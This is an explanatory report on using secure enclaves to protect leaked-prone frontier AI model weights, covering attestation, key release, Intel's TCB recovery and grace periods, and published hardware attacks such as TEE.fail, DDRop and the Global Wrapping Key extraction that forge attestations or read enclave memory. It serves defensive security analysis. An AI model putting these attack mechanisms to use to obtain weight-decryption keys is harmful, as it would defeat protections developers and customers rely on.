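# Enclave recovery and the permanence of leaked AI model weights

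## Enclaves, attestation and why model weights are put in them

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Interest in enclaves grew with cloud computing, because the owner of a rented computer can read its memory. AI developers can now also use enclaves to run a valuable model on someone else's hardware without handing over the model. Researchers have broken a number of enclave designs, and the manufacturers have responded with updates and new keys. In December 2026, closed frontier models became available to run in customers' own buildings, which made it a practical question whether such repairs are enough to protect model weights.

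### What weights are, and why a computer has to decrypt them

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At one or two bytes per weight, a trillion weights make a file of one or two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Running the model, called inference, means turning the user's request into numbers and combining them with the weights in a long series of matrix multiplications. The order and layout of these operations is the model's architecture. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model or alter it, for example by training it further.

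Model weights can stay encrypted in storage, but inference ordinarily requires decrypting them because the multiplications need the actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands. Every working deployment therefore holds the weights in readable form somewhere in memory, and an enclave is meant to isolate that memory.

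### Why a developer would use someone else's hardware

The white paper distinguishes three roles. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights from the other two parties. The data owner supplies the inputs and receives the outputs, and wants to hide both. The service provider runs the computers, in a cloud or on a customer's premises, and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights or the data. None of them wants to have to trust the others. One organisation may fill two roles. A bank that runs a model on its own servers is both data owner and service provider, and the model owner also sees it as a party that might steal the weights.

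Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data secrecy and model secrecy as independent goals, and a system can achieve either without the other. In most product announcements, companies promise that nobody will see the customer's data but say little about the weights, so the distinction is easy to miss.

The most familiar reason to let weights leave a developer's own servers is to offer the model on another firm's cloud. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, operates the inference stack for Claude models on its Bedrock service, while Anthropic operates it on the separate Claude Platform. Developers may also want to place models on servers close to users to reduce network delay. Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, cannot legally send certain data outside their own systems, so the model has to run inside those systems.

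Enclaves could also serve a less commercial purpose, which is outside evaluation. An auditor may want to test a model on machines that the developer does not run, and the developer may be unwilling to hand over the weights. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) points to several proposals for "attestable evaluations", which would use enclaves to prove what software an evaluation ran.

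### Isolation and attestation

An enclave's hardware keeps the operator out by blocking access to the enclave's memory, even for the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones. Many designs also encrypt data on its way from the processor to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read. Debugging tools that would let an operator pause and inspect a program do not work inside the enclave. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single application, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, so developers can run ordinary software without rewriting it.

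Besides isolation, a remote developer needs a way to tell a real enclave from an ordinary server that imitates one. Attestation provides this through a signed statement from the hardware saying what code runs in the enclave and at which security version. The hardware signs the statement with a secret attestation key, whose authority comes from another secret key, unique to each chip, that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. As Gloria Z explains, the chip uses this fused key to certify its attestation keys, and a chain of certificates leads from there to a root certificate that belongs to the hardware vendor. Without the chain, the developer could not tell whether the signing key belonged to a genuine chip.

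### One launch, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a bank's data centre. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the launch goes roughly as follows.

1. The encrypted weights arrive. The developer encrypted them beforehand and left the weight-decryption key with a key broker, a server that gives out keys only under fixed conditions (cloud companies call theirs a key management service). The bank's staff can copy the file, but they cannot read it.

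2. The enclave starts and the hardware measures it. The bank's server loads a program whose only task is to fetch, decrypt and run a model. The processor computes a hash of each stage of the start-up and of the program itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The program contains no secrets of the developer's, since the bank's engineers could take it apart and find them. The only secrets on the machine so far belong to the hardware, namely the fused key, the attestation key and the key for encrypting memory.

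3. The hardware signs an attestation. The enclave first creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the public key goes into the attestation beside the measurement. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator of the kind that does the heavy arithmetic of inference, has an attestation chain of its own, and the enclave can bundle the two statements.

4. The key broker checks the attestation. It follows the certificates up to the vendor's root and compares the measurement with the one that the developer has approved. No secret changes hands yet.

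5. The broker releases the key. It encrypts the weight-decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it over. The message may cross the bank's network, but only the enclave has the private key that opens it. This is key release, and it is the developer's last chance to refuse.

6. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them into accelerator memory. Where the accelerator has enclave features, the processor's enclave can re-encrypt the weights for the trip across the physical connection, and the accelerator decrypts them into its private memory. In another variant the accelerator obtains the key directly and the processor passes along data that it cannot read. Where the accelerator lacks such features, designers can attach it to the processor's enclave, but then the weights cross the connection unencrypted, and the white paper concedes that this approach "is not airtight".

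Frontier models are too large for a single enclave, as Gloria Z notes, so a real launch spreads the weights over many accelerators connected by fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links out of their analysis.

The secrets differ a good deal in what they are worth to a thief.

| Secret | Where it is during the launch | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fused hardware key | In the chip, from manufacture | Certify attestation keys that the chip never made |
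| Attestation key | In the protected part of the hardware | Sign false attestations, so that an unprotected machine passes for an enclave and receives the weight-decryption key |
| Weight-decryption key | With the key broker, and after step 5 also in the enclave | Decrypt any copy of the encrypted file, including one taken long before |
| Weights | In encrypted storage until step 6, then readable in enclave and accelerator memory | Run and alter the model, with no further need of the enclave or the keys |

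Stealing an encrypted file can still do harm, as the third row shows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone copies the file at step 1 and keeps it until they can decrypt it. A later compromise of the key broker would make that possible, as would a breakthrough in code-breaking or a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

### What has to work

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure. For the launch above, it includes the processor and its firmware, the accelerator and its driver, the loading program and all its libraries, and any hypervisor that enforces the isolation. The white paper assumes an attacker who controls everything else, including the host machine, the network and the storage. It also quotes the aim of the Confidential Computing Consortium,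 an industry group, to make attacks on a running enclave economically or logically unviable. That standard is relative to the value of the contents and does not guarantee that nobody can get in.

The loading program is a particular risk because it handles the weights in readable form and could send them out of the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit its source code. An audit is of limited use if the finished program differs from the source, so they also recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the code independently and checks that the results match.

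A developer must also choose where to run the key broker. The cloud provider's own key service is convenient and has ready-made support for checking attestations, but an intruder who captures the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy, grant himself access and decrypt the weights without breaking the enclave. Running the broker on the developer's own machine avoids relying on the provider, but the developer then has to build a secure key server and validate attestations correctly, both of which are hard. The remaining option is to run the broker inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. The white paper interprets the top two of the five security levels proposed by the research institute RAND as requiring this, but notes that it is awkward in some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage.

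All of this protects the weights during inference only. A careless backup in the developer's own offices would defeat it.

### Closed models outside their developers' data centres

The clearest current case dates from 2 December 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), customers can now run Claude models in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, which contain either Amazon's Trainium accelerators or NVIDIA's. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models on offer, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same product.

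It is less certain how much these models are already running on customers' premises. Amazon names Petrobras, Forlex and the Turkish bank Akbank as organisations "looking to" bring Claude in, while Wheatley writes that Akbank is using it.

The isolation comes from Nitro v7, the latest version of Amazon's security hardware, which Amazon says provides "Zero Operator Access" to the accelerators. Amazon also says that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed the arrangement. The report also suggests a commercial motive, since companies increasingly adopt open models that they can run on their own hardware, and AI Factories takes a closed model into data centres that it could not otherwise enter.

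Zero Operator Access meets the isolation half of the definition of an enclave, but it does not by itself establish that Anthropic releases a weight-decryption key only after receiving an attestation, as in the launch above. Outsiders also cannot easily check such a claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge this difficulty and note that a third party reviewed operator access in the Nitro system, though that review predates version 7.

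Other products use the same technology to protect customers' data. The Canadian developer Cohere now runs inference in its Model Vault service using confidential computing, the industry's term for work inside enclaves. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, says the aim is to keep enterprise data out of reach of both Cohere and cloud providers.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, is designed specifically for model weights and ties them to approved hardware. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the situation it addresses, in which the customer operates the infrastructure and the provider wants only an approved serving application to be able to use its weights. This is checked before the first request, and the check must keep working through software updates and expired authorisations.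 The standard is at an early stage, and its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### The argument against relying on repair

When someone breaks an enclave design, its maker turns to TCB recovery, a procedure that combines an update, new keys and attestations that reveal which machines nobody has updated. Enclaves can then go back to work. The argument that this is not enough for frontier weights has four premises:

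1. Attackers keep breaking enclaves, and the makers of enclaves rely on repair afterwards.
2. Repair protects only what its owner can replace, or what no attacker has yet read.
3. A developer can neither replace leaked weights nor recall them.
4. The harm of a leak lasts long enough to matter.

Developers must therefore judge an enclave for frontier weights by how likely a first successful theft is, rather than by how quickly the enclave can be repaired.

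## How enclave makers recover from a break, and which breaks they cannot repair

Intel numbers its TCB recoveries, and the count reached 21 in February 2026. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a page that lists fixes by processor, dates five of them between February 2024 and February 2026. Intel starts a recovery whenever a vulnerability or some other update changes the TCB, so not all of them responded to an attack. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* (2026), a set of blog essays from Unmitigated Risk, counts more than fifty distinct attacks published since 2017. One of them, HyperTheft in 2024, extracted model weights.

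Enclave makers can recover from many of these attacks, though often slowly. They cannot recover from a circuit flaw that no firmware can work around, or from the exposure of a key burned into the chip at the factory. Researchers have demonstrated both since October 2025.

### How a recovery works

Each part of the TCB that Intel can update carries a security version number, as the Intel engineer Anati explained in *TEE* (2016). Intel raises the number when it fixes a security flaw in that part, and the chip mixes the number into the keys that it computes from its fused key, roughly like this:

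K(v) = f(R, v)

Here R is the fused root key, v is the version number and K(v) is the key for that version. A chip that holds R can compute K(v) at once, but the function f is one-way, so a thief who holds K(v) cannot work back to R. The hardware lets a chip running version 5 compute the keys for version 5 and earlier, but not the key for version 6. The chip can therefore still open data that it stored before the last update.

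The important key for attestation is the certification key, which the chip uses to certify its attestation keys. Suppose attackers find a flaw in version 5 and steal K(5) from a server. Intel then recovers as follows.

1. Intel writes a fix. Often this is new microcode, the lowest layer of code in a processor. Nobody can alter a chip's circuits after manufacture, but Anati points out that microcode can get round many flaws in them.

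2. The fix brings version number 6. Once a server has loaded it, the chip computes K(6). The thief cannot do the same, and neither can a server without the fix.

3. Intel issues a certificate for the new key. The certificate leads to the same Intel root as before, so verifiers do not have to change whom they trust.

4. Intel publishes new TCB information. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, describes this as in effect a signed summary of which security updates exist and which versions are insecure.

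5. Verifiers load the new information and compare it with each attestation they receive. The key broker in the bank's launch now sees version 5 as "OutOfDate" and can refuse key release.

Refusing version 5 also makes the stolen key useless for forgery. A forger who signs with K(5) looks the same as a server that nobody has updated, so Intel does not need to find out which server lost its key, or even whether one did.

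Updates alone do not fix every flaw. For some, the operator must also change a setting, for example by turning off hyper-threading (which lets two programs share a processor core), and the machine receives the status "ConfigurationNeeded". For others, the enclave's author must change the program, and the machine receives the status "SWHardeningNeeded". Intel supplies no data that would show a verifier whether the author has made those changes. A model developer can accept this because it wrote or approved the loading program itself.

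### Updating a machine that is already running

A server can load new microcode at any time, and the fix works from then on, but updating the attestation is harder. An enclave that started under the old microcode may already have leaked its secrets, or may depend on keys that the old microcode produced. An SGX machine's attestation therefore reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine last started, as Intel (2021) explains in a white paper on runtime updates. Originally, only a restart could clear that record.

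Intel later added a faster method. The operator loads the microcode, shuts down every enclave and empties the memory that the processor reserves for them. A processor instruction called EUPDATESVN checks that this memory is empty, generates new internal keys and advances the recorded version number. The operator can then relaunch the enclaves. Emptying the memory guarantees that no enclave from before the fix keeps running with an attestation that it is fixed. It also stops any model running inside an enclave, so the operator has to repeat the whole launch, including key release.

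Intel offers a comparable option for TDX, in which the hypervisor replaces the TDX module (the firmware that manages protected virtual machines) without a restart. Neither option covers every fix, because some take full effect only when the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, loads them. For the August 2025 recovery, Intel told owners of TDX servers to get a new BIOS from the manufacturer.

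### The wait for a BIOS update

BIOS updates come from companies such as Dell and Lenovo, which check them carefully for each product because a bad one can damage the motherboard. In *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long these companies take to deliver security fixes. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers, identified about 173,000 microcode updates inside, and looked up when each product first received the fix for any of six well-known SGX flaws. The median wait after public disclosure ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days.

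Real delays were probably longer. The researchers assumed that every product that could receive a fix had received it by the end of the survey, and they counted the days until an update became available, not until it was installed.

In a talk on *SGX.Fail*, two of the paper's authors, Genkin and Garman, gave a longer range of 37 to 329 days for how long manufacturers took to respond after major SGX flaws became public. In the paper itself, that range covers all Intel microcode updates, security-related or not, and is counted from when a new version first appears in any manufacturer's BIOS. The figures for security fixes are shorter and more relevant to recovery.

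AMD's microcode took longer to arrive, with a median of 98 days against 61 for Intel by the same broad measurement. Lenovo took 1,043 days for AMD, though the researchers suspect that their method inflated that number. In February 2025 Google also disclosed a flaw in AMD's update mechanism, according to Unmitigated Risk. AMD processors used a weak hash when checking microcode signatures, which an attacker could exploit to load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP enclaves.

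Fixes for ordinary software arrive much sooner. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8 percent of vulnerabilities. Microsoft shipped three of the six SGX fixes through Windows within a week, but these updates did not help with attestation, because Windows loads microcode too late during start-up to change the version number.

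These figures may apply only partly to servers that hold model weights. The survey covered six makers of PCs and motherboards, and its machines used Intel's older attestation service, which Intel shut down in April 2025. A small group of professionally managed servers should get updates sooner than a home computer, and the runtime path can fix some flaws without a BIOS update. The survey is good evidence that the BIOS route is slow, but it does not predict how long a particular data centre would take.

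Installing updates is also only part of the delay, because Intel has to change its own records before attestation can identify machines that haven't been updated. Intel disclosed two SGX flaws on 9 August 2022, and two months later van Schaik and colleagues found that affected machines were still trusted. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023 at the latest. After the researchers reported that they had used the flaws to extract the master secret of the Secret Network blockchain, among other things, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines. Popular servers and desktops followed in January 2023.

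### Grace periods

After a vulnerability is disclosed, Intel deliberately gives machines a grace period before it reports them as out of date. Intel argues that if machines lost their trusted status on the day of disclosure, a service could lose a large share of its users, who had had no chance to update. Under the older attestation service, Intel answered every query itself and had to choose one grace period for everybody, although some companies wanted a longer one, some a shorter one and some none.

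The current system lets verifiers choose how long to keep using old verification data after a recovery. A verifier, or the data centre on its behalf, downloads Intel's verification data, including the TCB information, and checks attestations against that copy. According to Intel, the data typically expires after 30 days. A data centre that downloads a copy the day before a recovery can therefore keep using the old verdicts for about a month. Verifiers who want more time can set their software to accept expired data.

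The default grace period is much longer than a month. A verifier that requests "early" data gets the new verdicts on the day of disclosure. One that requests "standard" data, or does not specify, gets them 12 months later, as Intel told its customers. The verdicts from the August 2025 recovery became standard in August 2026. Those from February 2026 will become standard on 10 February 2027, so in December 2026 a verifier with default settings still accepts machines that lack February's fixes.

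Beekman, who works for the security company Fortanix, traced how the gap grew. Different versions of the TCB information used to be valid at the same time for at most six weeks. Intel extended this overlap to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell the versions apart, so an infrastructure provider could give it the older one and delay security updates for a year unnoticed. Fortanix reported the problem in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began to publish signed numbers that identify the newest version. Fortanix sells products in this market and so has a commercial interest in this account, but Intel's own dates confirm the twelve-month figure.

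The fix works only if the verifier checks the number. In the bank's launch, the key broker has to do this, and it is one of the details that make a self-built broker hard to get right.

### Refuse the machine or take the risk

An operator that learns of a break can refuse every machine without the fix, which protects its secrets but cuts off customers who may have no update to install. Or it can keep serving those machines and accept that anyone with a known attack can take what the enclave holds. Van Schaik and colleagues found neither option attractive. They showed that they could extract disc decryption keys from the enclave of PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program that accepted out-of-date machines.

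Intel treats it as normal for customers to accept some out-of-date machines, because a cloud company needs time to update a whole fleet. Customers may have to do so "within well-defined limits" to keep their business running. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its TCB (trusted computing base) level.

A model developer can refuse out-of-date machines more easily than the maker of a disc player can. It deals with a small number of data centres, knows who runs them, and can require prompt updates by contract. If the bank's server misses an update, the bank loses its local model until the server catches up, which is costly but affects only one customer. A sensible policy for weights would be to request "early" data, check the version number and allow no grace period.

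Even under that policy, every affected machine has the status "UpToDate" from the day someone discovers a flaw until Intel publishes a fix, so the broker has no grounds for refusing it. Researchers and manufacturers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix exists, and a thief who found one would keep it secret from the manufacturer too.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on fully updated servers. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, to observe the encrypted traffic between them. *Poster*, a short account of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, puts the cost below $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier research had cited about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

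The researchers took the certification key, K(v), from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate". This let them certify their own attestation keys and sign attestations for SGX and TDX enclaves that did not exist. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not protect against someone monitoring the wires.

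The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted form, so patterns in the data stay visible after encryption. The encryption engine is part of the silicon, and Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change it.

The most serious result for AI is that forging a processor's attestation also undermines trust in NVIDIA's accelerators. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that a server with confidential accelerators relies on the processor's enclave to establish trust in the accelerator. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's attestation, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then passed NVIDIA's check while running accelerator workloads, including a front end for a language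 model, with no enclave protection, and they did not have to break the accelerator to do it. A forger who could do this would also pass the key broker's check and receive the weight-decryption key.

If Intel ran a TCB recovery anyway, raising the version number would retire the stolen K(v), but the memory encryption would still have the same weakness. Anyone with the same equipment could then extract K(v+1). A recovery helps only if the update fixes the weakness that exposed the key.

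Intel could also revoke the certificate of the one chip whose key leaked, but someone would have to know which chip it was. Keysight (2025), writing about two earlier attacks on the previous generation of memory, explains why this is difficult. Each processor has its own key, so a leak compromises only one processor's identity. But a verifier cannot tell whether an attestation came from the chip or from a thief with the chip's key, so one stolen key can fool every verifier that accepts any genuine processor.

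For the same reason, the need for physical access is less reassuring than people think. The thief can buy a genuine server of any accepted type instead of getting into the data centre the developer had in mind.

### Why the manufacturers will not treat it as a flaw

In *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of disclosure, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it does not plan any mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had published advisories but that NVIDIA had not replied.

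The manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operator guards the hardware, and their documents had stated that limit for years. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers buy enclaves so that they need not trust the operator. The essays on Unmitigated Risk add that cloud providers have physical access to every server they run.

For model weights, the strength of the objection depends on who owns the building. A developer that rents machines from a large cloud company has some reason to rely on that company's guards and cameras. If a bank runs the model in its own data centre, the enclave is supposed to keep the bank out, even though the bank has physical access to the servers. AWS AI Factories falls between these cases because Amazon runs the machines in the customer's building. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, not Amazon's Nitro hardware,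 so their results do not show whether Nitro would be any more secure.

Some enclave users have reacted by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches. One verifies that the processor is in a known cloud facility. The stricter one accepts only individual processors listed as being in secure places. This would stop a thief with a second-hand server, because that server would not be on the list.

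It would not stop a thief who extracted a listed processor's key before the data centre installed the processor. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's support forum, a customer named Elod pointed out that someone could extract the key months or years earlier, for instance before selling the processor second-hand, and use it later. Elod asked Intel what procedure it supports for restoring trust in such a processor and how long that takes. The question had no reply as of November 2025.

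### The Global Wrapping Key

On 31 March 2026, Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from an Intel Gemini Lake chip. This break reaches R itself, which TEE.fail did not.

In August 2024, Ermolov extracted the two fused root keys of such a chip, one for attestation and one for sealing stored data. Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was encrypted and that an attacker would have to break the encryption to misuse it. Lauverjat agreed in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, explaining that the fuses hold the root keys only in encrypted form. The key that decrypts them, the Global Wrapping Key, is built into the circuitry and is the same in every chip made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuits. Lauverjat, whose company Mithril Security built an SGX product for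 AI inference, concluded that no action was necessary. But he warned that the security of these chips now depended on the wrapping key alone, and that attackers who obtained it could forge attestations. Ermolov obtained the wrapping key nineteen months later.

TCB recovery cannot repair the theft of R. Recovery works because a thief with K(5) cannot compute K(6), but a thief with R can compute the key for every version, including those Intel has not yet released. To shut the thief out, Intel would have to change R, but the factory burned R into fuses, which manufacturers use because nobody can rewrite them.

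The remaining option is revocation, which means refusing the affected chips permanently. Lauverjat expected Intel to do that if the chips' attestation ever failed completely. In its milder published response, Intel (2026) told customers to install existing updates, advised computer makers to configure their machines properly, and promised to update its attestation service. On its forum, Intel described the change it then made for one of the two affected chip models as "informational"; the change was a reference to a revised security advisory. The end of a chip's servicing life may eventually have the same effect as revocation, because from the first recovery after servicing ends, Intel no longer lets the chip attest as up to date.

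In practice the damage is small. Gemini Lake is a family of low-power chips for consumer devices, which Intel sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron. Intel says Ermolov had physical access to machines that lacked updates and had a protective setting switched off, and that he built on vulnerabilities dating back as far as 2017. TDX is not affected. No developer would run a frontier model on such a chip, and a key broker that accepts only server processors already excludes the whole family.

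The result also does not automatically carry over to servers. Server chips come from different masks, so this wrapping key is of no use against them, and nobody has publicly shown the same extraction on a Xeon, Intel's server line. Ermolov concluded more generally that a hardware root of trust is "not unshakable". This is fair in principle, since a server's fuses are as permanent as a Pentium's. But how likely someone is to reach those fuses depends on defences that vary between designs, and a single break of an old consumer chip is weak evidence of how likely that is on a server.

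### New breaks since the summer of 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper attack related to TEE.fail. The parts for its device cost $159, not counting development and assembly. The device runs at full speed, whereas earlier devices for current memory had to slow the machine down, which made them easier to notice. An attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) also lists Intel's server version of SGX among the affected technologies.

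DDRop makes the server keep using old data as if it were current, without reading the encrypted traffic. The memory encryption in these processors keeps data secret but cannot check that it is fresh. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to give a virtual machine they controlled the measurement of a legitimate one, so that it passed attestation. They could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Because of the forged measurement, a developer's key broker may release the weight-decryption key to a program the developer never approved. Debug mode would expose a key that the broker had released to an approved program.

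Intel named TDX's stronger integrity setting as a defence when the earlier interposers appeared, according to Keysight. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the setting would protect other customers' virtual machines but would not stop the forged attestation. The Battering RAM researchers, whose interposer worked on the older memory, had already told the press that a more advanced device might also work on the newer memory because the underlying problem remained, SecurityWeek reported.

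AMD's enclaves have also suffered breaks that require no physical access, though physical attacks have drawn most of the attention. *Mior* (2026), also from September, presents a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack interferes with the routing of data inside the processor while the machine starts up, leaving critical memory protections uninitialised even though the start-up checks pass. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines or forge valid attestations. AMD cannot call this attack out of scope, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor.

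*SKYFALL* (2027), a paper for a conference next year, recovers data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, partly through gaps in the fixes that AMD had issued against an earlier family of attacks. It too needs only privileged software on the host. A verifier would have seen a fully repaired machine even though it was still leaking data. AMD has assigned the flaw a new vulnerability number, which starts another round of repairs.

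| Attack | What the researchers obtained | What it took | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel certification key from an up-to-date server; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Physical access, control of the host, under $1,000 | No. The encryption engine is in the silicon |
| Global Wrapping Key (March 2026) | The key that decrypts the fused root keys of Gemini Lake chips | Physical access to an outdated, poorly configured consumer machine | No. Only refusing the chips helps |
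| DDRop (September 2026) | Forged TDX attestation; memory of other virtual machines | Brief physical access, control of the host, $159 in parts | Unlikely, since the memory encryption has no check for freshness |
| Mior (September 2026) | Memory of AMD virtual machines; forged attestation | Control of the host software | Probably, since the fault lies in start-up checks |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Data from AMD virtual machines | Control of the host software | Perhaps. Earlier fixes left the gap that it uses |

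### The prospects for a hardware fix

Memory encryption that varies from one write to the next and detects stale data would be a lasting defense against the interposers. Intel built something close to this in the SGX of 2016, which checked the integrity of enclave memory and protected it against replay, as Anati's slides show. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this design on servers because it supported 512 megabytes of encrypted memory and Intel wanted a terabyte. They call for more research on combining the stronger protection with large memory capacity. The trade-off is worse for frontier models, whose weights alone can fill one or two terabytes.

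In October 2026 Intel said that it would drop SGX after its upcoming generation of server processors, Diamond Rapids, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists secure connections to other devices and encryption that can withstand quantum computers among the additions to TDX. Both are useful for AI servers, but neither changes how the processor encrypts its main memory. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Any new hardware would protect only the data centres that buy it, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

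## What a recovery restores and what it leaves exposed

A successful TCB recovery makes an enclave trustworthy again. It removes the flaw, stops the old keys from passing attestation, and lets a key broker release secrets to the updated machine. But an attacker still has anything they copied before the repair, including any model weights.

### Recoverability and bounded lookback

Crews, in *Designing SGX Applications for Recoverability*, a poster that came out of a course at Stanford University, assumes that an attacker will compromise an enclave at some time tC. Two properties then describe how well an application copes:

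- **Recoverability:** actions at a later time tR stop the attacker from keeping access after tR.
- **Bounded lookback:** actions at an earlier time tB stop the attacker from compromising anything from before tB.

Changing the locks after a burglary is a recovery action, and shredding last year's papers before the burglary is a bounding action. Neither protects what the enclave held between the breach (tB) and the recovery (tR), so the attacker may have any of it.

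A companion poster, Crews's *A Formal Foundation for Recoverability*, formalizes this using traces, which are records of everything a program does in one run. A security property is recoverable if the program can perform some finite sequence of actions after the compromise such that the property still holds for the trace. Bounded lookback has the same definition, except that the actions come before the compromise. The attacker is "one-shot", able to exploit the program once, and Crews models the damage by allowing arbitrary changes to the trace from that moment. Crews then combines the two properties so that if a program performs a recovery action and later a bounding action, secrets from the interval between them stay safe from any compromise outside that interval. Crews leaves the full formal model and the proofs to future work.

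The definitions assume that the attacker does not get the keys fused into the processor, because otherwise the enclave could never again prove that it is genuine. Ermolov broke this assumption for one family of chips by extracting the Gemini Lake keys.

Crews's main example is EnclaveDB, a database that runs inside an SGX enclave and encrypts everything with a single key. Anyone who steals that key can read everything the database has stored or later stores, so EnclaveDB has neither property. Crews wrote a mock version of about a thousand lines that changes the key at intervals, and measured how much this slowed decryption.

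The posters differ on what key rotation achieves. In the formal poster, it provides both recoverability and bounded lookback. In the other, it provides only recoverability, and bounded lookback comes from a check on incoming requests. The second view is more plausible for a working database, which must be able to read its old records. If the enclave can fetch and decrypt a record from last year, an attacker who controls the enclave can do the same, however often the key has changed. Crews notes that bounded lookback is hard to achieve for confidentiality and that stored data makes both properties harder to achieve. Signal's contact discovery service already has both properties. It checks a user's address book against the list of Signal users and then discards the address book.

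Model weights are an extreme case of stored data because inference needs the whole model in memory for as long as the service runs. A database operator could move old records out of the enclave's reach before a break, but a model developer has no older portion to remove.

### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Cryptographers have long studied the same two ideas for messages. Forward secrecy corresponds to bounded lookback, and post-compromise security corresponds to recoverability. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, a document on encrypted group chat from the IETF, the main internet standards body, defines both clearly.

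Under forward secrecy, an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic and then steals every current key still cannot read messages older than the oldest of those keys. MLS achieves this with a chain of secrets, one for each message. The program computes each secret from the previous one with a one-way function, so nobody can calculate an earlier secret from a stolen one. The program must also delete each key as soon as it has used it, but a phone that has been offline for months may still hold keys that should have been deleted.

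Post-compromise security protects messages sent after a group recovers from a compromise. Suppose an attacker learns all of Alice's secrets, and Alice later updates her keys. Once the other members have processed the update, the attacker can no longer read the group's new messages. The guarantee does not cover messages sent before she updated her keys.

In *On post-compromise security* (2016), Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt gave the first definitions of this property and proved that protocols can achieve it. It looks impossible at first because, as Garratt explains in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (2018), an attacker with a bank's long-term key can do everything the bank would do, so Alice cannot tell them apart. Garratt describes two ways around this, and both have counterparts in enclaves.

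Sometimes an attacker can use a key for a while but can't copy it, for example because a hardware module protects it. Security can then return once the attacker loses access to the module. A badly designed protocol still fails, because the attacker can prepare signatures in advance and use them later. The other party can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the signature must include. A key broker gets the same protection by issuing a new challenge for each attestation, since old attestations will not match it.

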